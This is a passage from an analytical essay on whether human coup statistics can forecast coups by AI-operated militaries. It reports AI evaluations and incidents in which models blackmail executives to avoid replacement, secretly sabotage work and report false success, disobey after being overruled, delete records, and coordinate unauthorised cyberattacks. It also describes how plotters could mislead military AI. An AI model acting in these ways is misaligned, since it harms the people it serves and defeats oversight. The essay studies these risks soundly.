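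Davidson and colleagues recommend building military AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, but they expect this to be difficult. The systems would often have less information about the situation than a human officer, and a president could give them false information. He could also use a powerful AI adviser to find a legal argument that the military systems would accept, even one that any human officer would reject as absurd.

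### Obedience and the duty to refuse

Obedience that protects a president from his army can also help him use the army against everyone else. The effect differs between the kinds of AI-operated military:

| Force | Coup against the executive | Self-coup by the executive |
|---|---|---|
| Officer-commanded automated force | Plotters need fewer people | The executive needs fewer willing officers |
| Obedient AI force that accepts the executive's orders | Very hard without control of the command system | Very easy, because nobody in the force would refuse |
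| Self-directed AI force | Depends on the AI commanders' aims | Depends on whether the plan suits those aims |

A country with an obedient AI force might therefore go decades without an entry in Powell and Thyne's data even though its constitution was in more danger than before. Requiring the AI systems to refuse unlawful orders would reduce that danger, but it would bring back some of the risk of a coup, because plotters could leave the president undefended by convincing the systems that his orders were unlawful.

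Somebody would have to decide what counts as unlawful, and Davidson and colleagues find a danger in each answer they consider. If the systems followed the intentions of whoever wrote their instructions, those people could have intentions that nobody else could see in the text. If the systems deferred completely to a court, the judges could seize power by issuing rulings. If the systems interpreted the law themselves, they might act on a loophole that nobody had anticipated. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing the systems on enormous numbers of unlikely and even absurd cases before deployment.

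The systems would also need enough information to recognise the plan. A president could divide a self-coup into orders that look harmless separately, such as guarding a building, closing a road and escorting a legislator home. To detect the plan, a person or system would have to compare the orders given to different units. That person or system would have information on everything the army was doing, and so would be valuable to anyone attempting a coup.

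Even a very accurate system would usually be wrong when it refused an order, because unlawful orders are rare. Coup forecasts produce so many false alarms for the same reason. Suppose that one in a thousand orders is unlawful, and that the system refuses 95 per cent of unlawful orders and 1 per cent of lawful ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would refuse nine or ten unlawful ones and about a hundred lawful ones. Officials would soon demand a way to override it, and a president planning a self-coup could use the override. Sending refused orders to a judge would be safer, and about 110 cases in 10,000 would be manageable. But a judge may be too slow in a real emergency, and a president could arrest the judge.

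A military could refuse to support a self-coup by doing nothing or by defending the legislature. A force that did nothing would be less able to seize power itself, but it would leave legislators to face the president's police alone. To defend them, the force would have to decide by itself when to use violence against the government, and letting it make that decision is close to giving it the power to stage a coup.

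The duty would also need protection from the people it restrains. A president who could order engineers to retrain the systems could remove it before attempting a self-coup. Requiring the consent of the legislature or a court for any change would make this harder, but it would also slow repairs to dangerous faults.

Some of the other rules that Davidson and colleagues suggest depend less on a machine's judgement. Large operations would need the approval of several officials, so that no one person could command enough automated weapons for a coup. An emergency switch, separate from the AI itself, could shut the weapons down. More tentatively, they suggest banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens and leaving any domestic uprising to human soldiers.

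A ban on firing would be fairly easy to test but might not be enough. Troops closed the parliaments in Lima and Tunis without a battle, and a line of armed machines could do the same without firing. Keeping automated units out of the capital would prevent that, but the government would then have to pay human soldiers to guard it and accept that they might refuse orders or stage a coup themselves.

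## What tests and incidents show about AI dispositions

Whether a self-directed AI force would attempt a coup depends on what its commanders were disposed to do. We can't learn this from coup data, because every officer in them was human. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give AI models a reason to disobey, and from incidents in which models did things nobody had authorised. None of it concerns military command. The models were handling a company's email, doing research, looking for security flaws or answering requests for advice.

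### The threat of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study, tested how 16 models from several developers behaved when a company planned to replace them. Each model played an assistant that read all of a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down later that day. The assistant had been told to promote American interests, a goal the company had dropped in its new strategy. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent, and GPT-4o in 15 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick did so in none, but its rate rose to 12 per cent after the researchers added a little to the prompt.

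Replacement is the closest thing to a purge that a model can face, and Anthropic varied the threat of it separately from the conflict over goals. No model misbehaved when neither was present, but either one alone led some models to act harmfully. In the runs with only the threat, the emails described the successor as a better model with the same priorities. A government therefore couldn't assume that AI commanders would accept replacement just because their successors shared their aims. It also couldn't rely on simply prohibiting harmful behavior, since models often disobeyed direct commands against it.

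The main objection is that the scenario made blackmail look like the only option left, because the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the board was out of reach. Anthropic acknowledged this when it published the study, as Fortune (2025) reported, and found that models generally preferred ethical means when they had any. The 96 per cent therefore measures how often a model chose harm over failure when those were its only options, not how often it would face that choice. Models might also have treated the story as fiction, but when Anthropic asked Claude to judge whether the situation was a test before acting, it misbehaved more in the runs where it said the situation was real.

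According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test. But in the safety report for Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic wrote that the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests, and that it did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency.

Anthropic found that training a model on scenarios very similar to a blackmail test reduced blackmail but didn't improve behaviour on a separate assessment. Training a model to give people thoughtful advice about their ethical dilemmas improved results on both. Training can therefore change dispositions, but a good test score is weak evidence of a model's general disposition if the training closely resembled the test. Anthropic concedes that its audits can't yet rule out that Claude would choose to take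 catastrophic action on its own.

### Open and secret disobedience

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed twelve newer models in a fictional AI laboratory. In the scenario, the model had objected to an experiment because it would remove an AI system's ability to withdraw its consent. The project leader had overruled the model and restricted where it could post.

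In 11 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work while presenting it as legitimate. In one of those runs, it made the experiment ineffective, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked directly. Kimi K2.6 secretly did something unauthorised in one of its 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Open disobedience, in which a model blocked or changed the work without permission but told the team, was much more common. Every model did this in at least two of its 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did it in 13.

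An officer who openly refuses an order gives his superiors a chance to overrule or replace him, while one who pretends to comply is already behaving like a conspirator. In both kinds of run, the models put their own judgement above their superior's, which is the attitude Finer feared in officers. But they were objecting to the treatment of AI systems, not trying to decide who should govern a country.

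The rates are rough, partly because Lynch and colleagues were searching for scenarios that would produce failures and developed this one mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model also had only 20 runs, so one that never secretly sabotaged the work in its 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16 per cent. Gemini's output mentioned in 12 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight, so suspicion of a test doesn't clearly explain its behaviour.

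Another of their scenarios shows how much one model's behavior can vary between runs. GPT-5.5 was working for a founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. In one run, it sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved and deleted the record of the payment when the founder asked. It refused only when he told it to rewrite the board's minutes. In another run, it warned the investors after he had ordered it to stop acting. If a president divided a self-coup into routine-looking orders, such a system might carry out most of them before refusing, or it might act against him.

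### Requests for help in taking power

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on 576 requests for help in shifting power. Models refused 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power without anyone else losing it, 14.5 per cent of requests to make someone else lose power, and 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from someone else. In this last group, they refused 41.3 per cent of requests to take power from a whole society and 13.8 per cent of requests to take it from one person. Models' average refusal rates ranged from about 1 to 35 per cent.

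The models gave at least some help with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. This is less alarming than it sounds because the requests mentioned no means, and many people seek power over others lawfully, for example by standing for election. The models were also only giving advice, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. An AI commander would receive orders to act, and would probably know far more about the situation than could be described in a request of about a hundred words.

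In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that varied by country and by whether they would help people organise. They found that a model's refusals can reflect political boundaries as well as general caution. Models from Chinese developers were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. These models also tended to refuse requests to mobilise people, even peacefully and in support of the government. An AI-operated force with that disposition might treat citizens who gathered to defend their parliament as the threat. The models that refused most often weren't the hardest to get around by rewording a request, so a high refusal rate wouldn't guarantee resistance to a determined plotter.

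According to Martorell and colleagues, Anthropic states that its models should not help to concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI states that its models should not erode civic participation. Lynch and colleagues quote other rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which forbid secret sabotage and deceiving the people it works for. They add that Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini. Together, Anthropic's rules imply that a model should openly refuse to help with a self-coup. But models do not always follow their developer's rules. In some tests, Claude models resorted to manipulation, which broke the rule against deception.

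### Unauthorised attacks in 2026

The largest incident was in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps, could exploit flaws in software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task.

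The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents one counts. About 58 per cent of those that communicated joined it, as did over 90 per cent of the 533 that had been active in the group for at least four hours before it began. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a few per cent of the total took part. Most of the rest were never in the group, so their absence doesn't show that they would have refused. A discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong quotes one agent that judged the attack malicious and declined to take part.

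Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records. About 5 per cent of the attackers were copies of that model, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour on a smaller scale when it tested seven models on a hacking challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, which took place in 10 of 122 runs:

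| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. He refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that public versions have. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the challenge look impossible by permitted means, but agents overstepped even in some runs where they had what they needed.

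Anthropic also disclosed incidents in which it had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic notes that the models had received their usual safety training. These attacks are weak evidence of whether the models would knowingly harm anyone, but they suggest another way to misuse an obedient AI force. Plotters might persuade it to surround a real parliament by telling it that the operation was an exercise.

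### Overreach and political ambition

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". The comparison fits because genies in folk tales grant wishes in ways the wisher never intended. AISI concludes that its agents were fundamentally trying to complete their assigned task. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tasks impossible to complete as instructed, and they attacked the company mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge them.

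The incidents are evidence that the agents overreached, using forbidden means to achieve an assigned end, but they give little reason to think that the agents wanted political power. An agent that wanted power would seek control over people or institutions that none of its tasks required, and would try to keep that control after the task had ended.

Overreach could still produce a coup. Suppose a ministry orders an AI commander to keep the capital free of violence for a year, and the president then decides to withdraw the commander's forces. If the commander locked the president out of the command system and had him detained so that it could finish the task, it would have removed the sitting executive. In the plotters' formula, the payoff from success would then be completing the task rather than gaining the president's office.

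The two motives would also call for different predictors. Ambitious commanders should be more dangerous where control of the state is worth more. The danger from overreach should depend on whether commanders have tasks that they can't complete within the rules, or that their superiors may later want to abandon. Coup datasets don't record either condition. Cancelling a task would remove the motive for overreach only if the commander accepted the cancellation. In Anthropic's 2025 study, some models acted harmfully because the fictional company they worked for had moved away from the goal it had given them.

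Two findings don't fit neatly under overreach. Some models in that study resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even though they had no assigned goal to protect. Their behavior resembles that of an officer who wants to keep his post. And some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident put their own tasks at risk to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help "peers", and one researcher suggested that it came from training agents to collaborate. In an army, the same inclination might lead AI commanders to join a plot that one of them had started. However, Martorell and colleagues found that models were more likely to refuse a power grab when an AI agent requested it than when a person did. The results may differ because the agents at OpenAI already had a shared problem to solve.

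### Seven hundred copies

If 700 human officers joined a mutiny, each would have weighed his own career and conscience. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a single OpenAI research model, and they were reading each other's messages. Their decisions therefore provide much less information than 700 independent ones would. A standard formula for the effective size of such a sample is

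$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where *n* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the correlation between their decisions. Nobody has measured that correlation. If it were only 0.1, the 533 agents would be worth about ten independent ones, and at 0.5 they would be worth two. The high rate of participation is therefore strong evidence about one model in one situation, and weak evidence about AI systems in general.

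For a government that armed its forces with copies of one model, though, that model's behaviour would matter most. Any flaw in it would be present in every command post that used it, whereas a human general's flaw may be his alone. Copies don't always act alike, since Mythos 5 overstepped its limits in nine runs and stayed within them in 34. But if each of ten AI commanders had an independent 20 per cent chance of starting something unauthorised, the chance that at least one would do so is 89 per cent. The outcome would then depend on whether the others followed, as most of the agents in contact did in July 2026.

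### Why a test rate is not a coup rate

AISI's agents took at least one unsanctioned action in 8.2 per cent of runs, and 7.8 per cent of the country-years in Baker and colleagues' panel contain a coup, but the two rates are not comparable. Researchers build test situations, often because they expect them to cause trouble, whereas a country-year is a year of ordinary government in which officers may never have a serious opportunity to seize power. The events also differ, since none of the agents' unsanctioned actions was an attempt to remove a government.

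To turn a test rate into a yearly risk, a forecaster would need to know how often the situation arises. If *a* is the chance of misconduct each time and *n* is the number of times a year, the yearly risk is

$$1-(1-a)^n$$

provided that the occasions are independent. With *a* at 8.2 per cent, a situation that arose once a week would make misconduct almost certain within a year, at about 99 per cent. One that arose once in ten years would give a yearly risk of about 0.8 per cent. The same test result is compatible with both, and no existing armed force can show how often an AI commander would have a reason and an opportunity to turn on its government.

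## Whether regressions on human coups apply to AI-operated forces

Coup data provide yearly rates, which tests of AI models can't, but every rate comes from countries whose armies had human officers. External validity is how far a finding holds outside the conditions of the original study. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) quotes a definition by the methodologists William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell that covers changes in the people, the setting, the treatment and the outcome. Replacing human officers with AI systems could change all four.

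### Reweighting a finding for a new population

Researchers can sometimes correct for a change of population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when a causal effect measured in one population also tells us the effect in another, a property they call transportability. In their example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall result from Los Angeles would be wrong for New York. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the result for New York is

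$$P^*(y\mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y\mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here *x* is the treatment, *y* is the outcome and *z* is an age group. The expression *do*(*x*) means that the researchers assigned the treatment rather than letting people choose it. *P* is a probability in Los Angeles and *P*\* is one in New York. The formula multiplies the chance of the outcome for each age group in Los Angeles by that age group's share of New York's population, then adds up the results.

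The same calculation could apply to coups. Suppose that a cut in military pay leads to a 10 per cent yearly risk of a coup attempt in countries where one brigade can seize the capital, and a 2 per cent risk elsewhere. If one brigade can seize the capital in half of the countries studied, the average risk after a pay cut is 6 per cent. In a new region where this is true of only a fifth of countries, the average risk is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 per cent.

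The formula corrects for a different mix of countries, but it is valid only if the effect within each group of countries is the same in both populations. Pearl and Bareinboim show that this condition can fail when researchers choose the wrong groups. If people were grouped by language skills instead of age, a New Yorker might be much older than someone in Los Angeles with the same skills, and so respond differently to the treatment. Grouping countries by military spending per soldier could fail in the same way, because the same figure might reflect good pay in a human army and expensive machines in an automated one.

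Coup researchers also start with weaker evidence, because nobody can randomly assign pay cuts to armies. If an estimate is biased because rulers raise pay when they fear a coup, reweighting it does not remove the bias.

### What changes when machines replace officers

A pay cut leads to a coup by way of somebody's resentment. Pearl and Bareinboim have a second formula for effects that work through an intermediate step:

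$$P^*(y\mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y\mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z\mid do(x))$$

In the coup example, *z* would now record whether the commanders are aggrieved after the pay cut. Human and AI commanders may differ in how often a cut causes a grievance, as long as those with the same grievance behave the same way. Suppose a cut leaves the officers aggrieved in 60 per cent of human armies, and the risk of an attempt is 9 per cent if they are aggrieved and 1 per cent if not. The overall risk is 5.8 per cent. If tests showed that a budget cut aggrieved AI commanders only 5 per cent of the time, the formula would give a risk of 1.4 per cent.

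This way of combining coup data with tests of AI models depends on the 9 per cent figure, which describes aggrieved people, who fear prison and have to find colleagues they can trust. An AI commander with what a tester classed as a grievance might act at once or never. Replacing the officers with AI therefore changes both how a pay cut leads to a grievance and how a grievance leads to an attempt. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that if every mechanism might differ between two populations, data from one provide no information about the other.

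Some mechanisms don't depend on officers. Foreign governments could still cut off aid after a coup, and citizens could still refuse to work for a new ruler. More data on human coups wouldn't show whether the mechanisms that do depend on officers apply to AI-operated forces. Another ten thousand country-years would only make the 9 per cent figure for human forces more precise.

*From Local to Global* (2019), a study of how far findings about fertility carry over between countries, formally states that for findings to carry over, the data must contain comparable cases for every combination of characteristics in the target population. A coup researcher could add a column to the dataset for whether AI systems command the army, but it would contain a 0 in every row, so no regression could estimate its coefficient. Without that column, a rich democracy with no past coups would be in the same group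 whether people or AI systems commanded its army.

Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, explain why a characteristic that never varies is a special problem. If an experiment on voter turnout covers both safe and competitive districts in Florida, researchers can reweight the results for a state with more competitive ones. If it covers only a safe district, they have no data on competitive ones to reweight. They would have to argue that they had measured everything that makes the effect differ between places. Egami and Hartman divide external validity into four parts, which could each fail for coups:

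| What may differ | In the coup data | In an AI-operated military |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Countries with human commanders | Countries whose commanders may be AI systems |
| Treatments | A purge dismisses or arrests officers | Engineers retrain or replace a model |
| Outcomes | Soldiers or officials try to remove the ruler | Someone may redirect the whole army from a keyboard |
| Settings | A ruler needs many people's cooperation | A ruler may need very few people |

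An automated force commanded by human officers differs least from the militaries in the coup data, because its commanders are still people who can resent a purge, while a self-directed AI force differs most.

Egami and Hartman also distinguish between transferring the size of an effect and transferring only its direction, which requires weaker assumptions. A forecaster might reasonably claim that a recession would raise the risk of a coup in an automated force commanded by human officers, without saying by how much. With AI commanders, even the direction of the effect could change.

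### When people change their behaviour in response

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised other economists for using past statistical relationships to predict the effects of new policies. Those relationships reflect decisions that people made under the old policies, and people decide differently when policies change. Past data seemed to show, for example, that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But once workers and firms expected the inflation, they would build it into wages and prices, and unemployment would rise again. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

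Estimates from past coups may not apply to AI-operated forces even where people remain in charge. The estimated effect of a palace guard reflects the fact that rulers created guards because they feared their officers. A ruler who trusted his AI-operated army might disband the guard, and another might keep it only for ceremonies. Having a guard would then no longer indicate that a ruler feared a coup, so the association between guards and coups would change even if guards were just as effective at stopping coups as before.

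Officers who learned that machines would replace them in two years would also have a reason to attempt a coup while they still had troops, as they do when they expect a purge. Findings about human officers should apply fairly well to this period, because the potential plotters would still be human. De Bruin's finding that coup attempts become more likely in the year after a ruler creates a rival force is particularly relevant. A model that used only income, growth and past coups would not account for this risk.

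Lucas was concerned with the same people making decisions under new rules. Automating command would also change who makes the decisions, which gives even less reason to expect the old statistical relationships to last. Lucas's critique led economists to look for the preferences and constraints behind such relationships, hoping these would be more stable. For coups, that would mean measuring disposition and opportunity separately.

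### One attempt rate, many explanations

Suppose that the yearly risk of an attempt equals the chance that commanders want to intervene (disposition) multiplied by the chance that conditions let them try (opportunity). A risk of 4 per cent is compatible with a strong wish and few openings, or a weak wish and many openings. If AI commanders had a disposition of 1 per cent and faced the same opportunity, these two explanations would give different predictions:

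| Human disposition | Opportunity | Risk with human officers | Risk with AI commanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 80% | 4% | 0.8% |

Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that the data would fit more than one explanation however many observations there were. The table shows only part of the possible range. Human disposition could be from 4 to 100 per cent, so the risk with AI commanders could be from 0.04 to 1 per cent, a 25-fold range. The range is this wide even though the example assumes that we know the AI commanders' disposition exactly and that automation leaves opportunity unchanged.

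Adding predictors doesn't solve the problem. If a predictor *x* can affect both disposition (*D*) and opportunity (*O*), the logarithm of the risk is

$$\log(\text{risk}) = (a_D + a_O) + (b_D + b_O)\,x$$

A regression estimates only the two sums in brackets. Suppose that *x* is military spending and that its overall coefficient is zero. Spending might have no effect, or it might make officers more content (−0.5) and better equipped to take the capital (+0.5). If AI commanders didn't care about pay, only the +0.5 would remain, and each unit of spending would raise the risk by about 65 per cent. A variable that fails to predict coups by human officers could therefore strongly predict coups by an automated force, so the negative findings may not transfer either.

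An event that changed only opportunity could narrow the range. Suppose a loyal garrison left the capital and the yearly risk rose from 4 to 12 per cent while the officers' wishes stayed the same. That would rule out a disposition of 5 per cent, because the risk can never be higher than the disposition. But Finer noted that a new opportunity can change what officers want.

The real data are just as ambiguous. Coup attempts have become rarer, while the share that succeed has stayed fairly steady. Baker and colleagues note that stronger regimes, weaker incentives or changes in what plotters know could each explain the decline. They can use their model to distinguish these explanations only by assuming that plotters ignore their chances of success.

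### Whether findings hold across regions and eras

Historical data offer a partial test of whether a predictor would still hold once AI replaces officers. If its effect differs greatly between Africa and Latin America, or changed greatly after the Cold War, it is unlikely to hold.

Slow growth predicts coups fairly consistently across regions. Friedman cites figures showing that growth was lower in years with a coup or similar change than in quiet years, by 4.5 percentage points in Africa and 2.5 in Asia. Other predictors are less consistent. In Marinov and Goemans' draft, elected governments were clearly safer from coups than others only after 1991. A coup in a neighbouring country was associated with more coups in Africa but fewer in Latin America, and population growth was associated with more coups in Africa in the 1960s but fewer in the worldwide data that Gassebner and colleagues used.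 These studies used different methods as well as different countries, so the methods may explain some of the disagreement.

Many studies control for region and decade. With these controls, average coup risk can differ between regions and decades, but each predictor is still assumed to have the same effect in all of them. To find out whether economic growth mattered more in one era than another, a researcher would have to estimate its effect separately for each era.

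The controls are still somewhat informative. When Baker and colleagues added regional controls to their simpler model, the income coefficient shrank by about a third and the democracy coefficient grew by about a third. Both kept their signs and remained statistically significant, but the drop for income suggests that part of its association with coups reflects differences between regions.

The average risk of an attempt is less stable. In the same model, it falls over time even when income, growth, democracy and the age of the regime stay the same. A country with a 10 per cent risk in 1960 and no change in these characteristics would have had a risk of about 3 per cent in 2000. A version with no variables other than time, which uses about twice as many country-years, gives a smaller fall, to about 7 per cent. Something the model doesn't measure therefore seems to have made attempts rarer,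 even though the officers were human throughout.

Gassebner and colleagues found less sign of such a change. In their regressions with region fixed effects, chance alone would produce differences as large as those that remained between decades 17 per cent of the time on average, and between regions 22 per cent of the time. They control for past coups and the time since the last one, which may absorb much of the decline. The decades may also have differed in ways the regressions couldn't clearly detect.

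Better results would still be limited evidence about AI forces, because humans commanded the militaries in every region and era studied. The end of the Cold War, for example, changed which foreign governments supported coup leaders, but officers still wanted promotion and feared prison. A finding that held both before and after 1991 therefore held despite a change in foreign patrons, but this does not show whether it would hold if AI replaced human commanders.

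### Three positions on transfer

Some forecasters might use the regressions as rough base rates. Without any data on AI-operated militaries, a starting estimate of a few per cent a year is at least based on real events, and it helps them avoid treating a vivid scenario as certain or impossible. Many of the conditions behind the estimate, such as weak courts and a disputed election, would still exist. The approach is reasonable for an automated force commanded by officers, provided the forecaster allows for the smaller number of people a plot would need.

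Using a human base rate as a rough estimate is much harder to defend for a self-directed AI force. A base rate is useful only when the new case resembles the old ones in what causes the outcome, and AI commanders might be far more or far less disposed to take power than human officers. In the example above, a human base rate of 4 per cent would be 4 to 100 times too high, but it would be too low if the AI commanders were eager to take power. The base rate isn't useful even as a rough estimate if nobody can say how far off it might be, or in which direction.

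Another position is that only the mechanisms of human coups carry over to AI-operated forces. A capital whose ministries, broadcasters and communications hub all lie within a few streets is easier to seize, whoever commands the troops. This approach uses findings about opportunity from coup research without assuming that machines have officers' motives. It also allows comparisons between countries. If two countries used the same AI commanders with the same disposition, and one country offered twice the opportunity for a coup, that country would have twice the risk, even if nobody knew how high either risk was.

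Analysts can't derive a probability from a mechanism whose effect hasn't been measured, and mechanisms often conflict. Removing soldiers means fewer people to recruit for a plot and fewer people to bribe. An analyst can therefore find a mechanism to support the view that automation is dangerous or the view that it is safe. To guard against this, analysts could state in advance which mechanisms they expect to outweigh the others and what evidence would change their minds.

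Some research on human coups would still be relevant to most AI-operated militaries. If a defence minister misused an obedient AI force, the minister's ambitions and fears would be human, so research on why people seize power would apply. The citizens would also be human, and people would still run foreign governments, at least for some time. The most sceptical position, that nothing transfers, is therefore too strong for most of these militaries. Pearl and Bareinboim do accept that nothing transfers to a population that differs drastically from the one studied, and the Lucas critique gives a further reason to expect old relationships to fail. But if nothing did transfer, we would have no estimate of the risk, and that would not be evidence that the risk is low.

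The mechanisms behind human coups are the best supported basis for judging coup risk from both obedient and self-directed AI forces. For an obedient force, they include the motives of the few people who can give or forge its orders. For a self-directed one, they mostly concern opportunity, so they can help show which countries would be most exposed, but not how likely a coup would be in any of them.

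### What simulations, exercises and partial automation could add

Researchers could use simulations to measure how AI commanders respond to a purge, a budget cut or a disputed election, changing one condition at a time and running the same scenario thousands of times. They could also put human officers through the same scenarios. If officers tried to seize power in 20 per cent of runs and AI commanders in 2 per cent, a forecaster might cut a human base rate of 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent. This assumes that the simulation distorts both groups' behaviour to the same degree. But officers may take risks in a simulation that they would not take in reality, and an AI model that detects a test may behave better than it would in a real crisis.

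A government could learn more about the opportunity for a coup by running exercises on its real command systems. It could hire a team to try to steal command credentials, block a transfer of authority or persuade units that an illegal order was lawful. The results would show how many people a plot needed and how long the defenders took to notice. They wouldn't show whether anyone with access would want to try, and a failed attempt would show only that the team's own methods didn't work.

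Partly automated forces would eventually let researchers compare human with AI command, which no existing dataset allows. They could record refused orders and unauthorised movements as well as coups, and would learn much sooner from these more common events. But governments would choose whether to automate. If those that feared their officers did so first, automation would look dangerous, as palace guards do, because it was adopted where the risk of a coup was already high.

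There would also be few coups for a very long time. At a yearly risk of 0.8 per cent, it would take about 370 country-years to reach a 95 per cent chance of at least one attempt, or almost 19 years with 20 automated armies. At 0.1 per cent, it would take about 3,000 country-years, or 150 years with the same 20 armies. A decade without a coup in those countries would therefore do little to distinguish the two risks in the earlier table.

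Evidence from half-automated armies could also mislead researchers about fully automated ones. In the earlier example of a self-coup that needed 20 officers, the chance that nobody refused was 12 per cent. Replacing ten of them with obedient machines raises it to 35 per cent. A researcher who extended that trend in a straight line would predict 58 per cent once all 20 had been replaced, but the true figure would be 100 per cent.

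The AI commanders might also change faster than researchers could study them. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, argues that when what social scientists study changes quickly, applying findings from one period to the next can cause serious errors. He was writing about the internet's effect on politics, but the problem would be worse for an army that installed a new model every year. Nineteen years of observations would then cover nineteen different commanders, and researchers could combine them only by assuming that the newest would behave like its predecessors.
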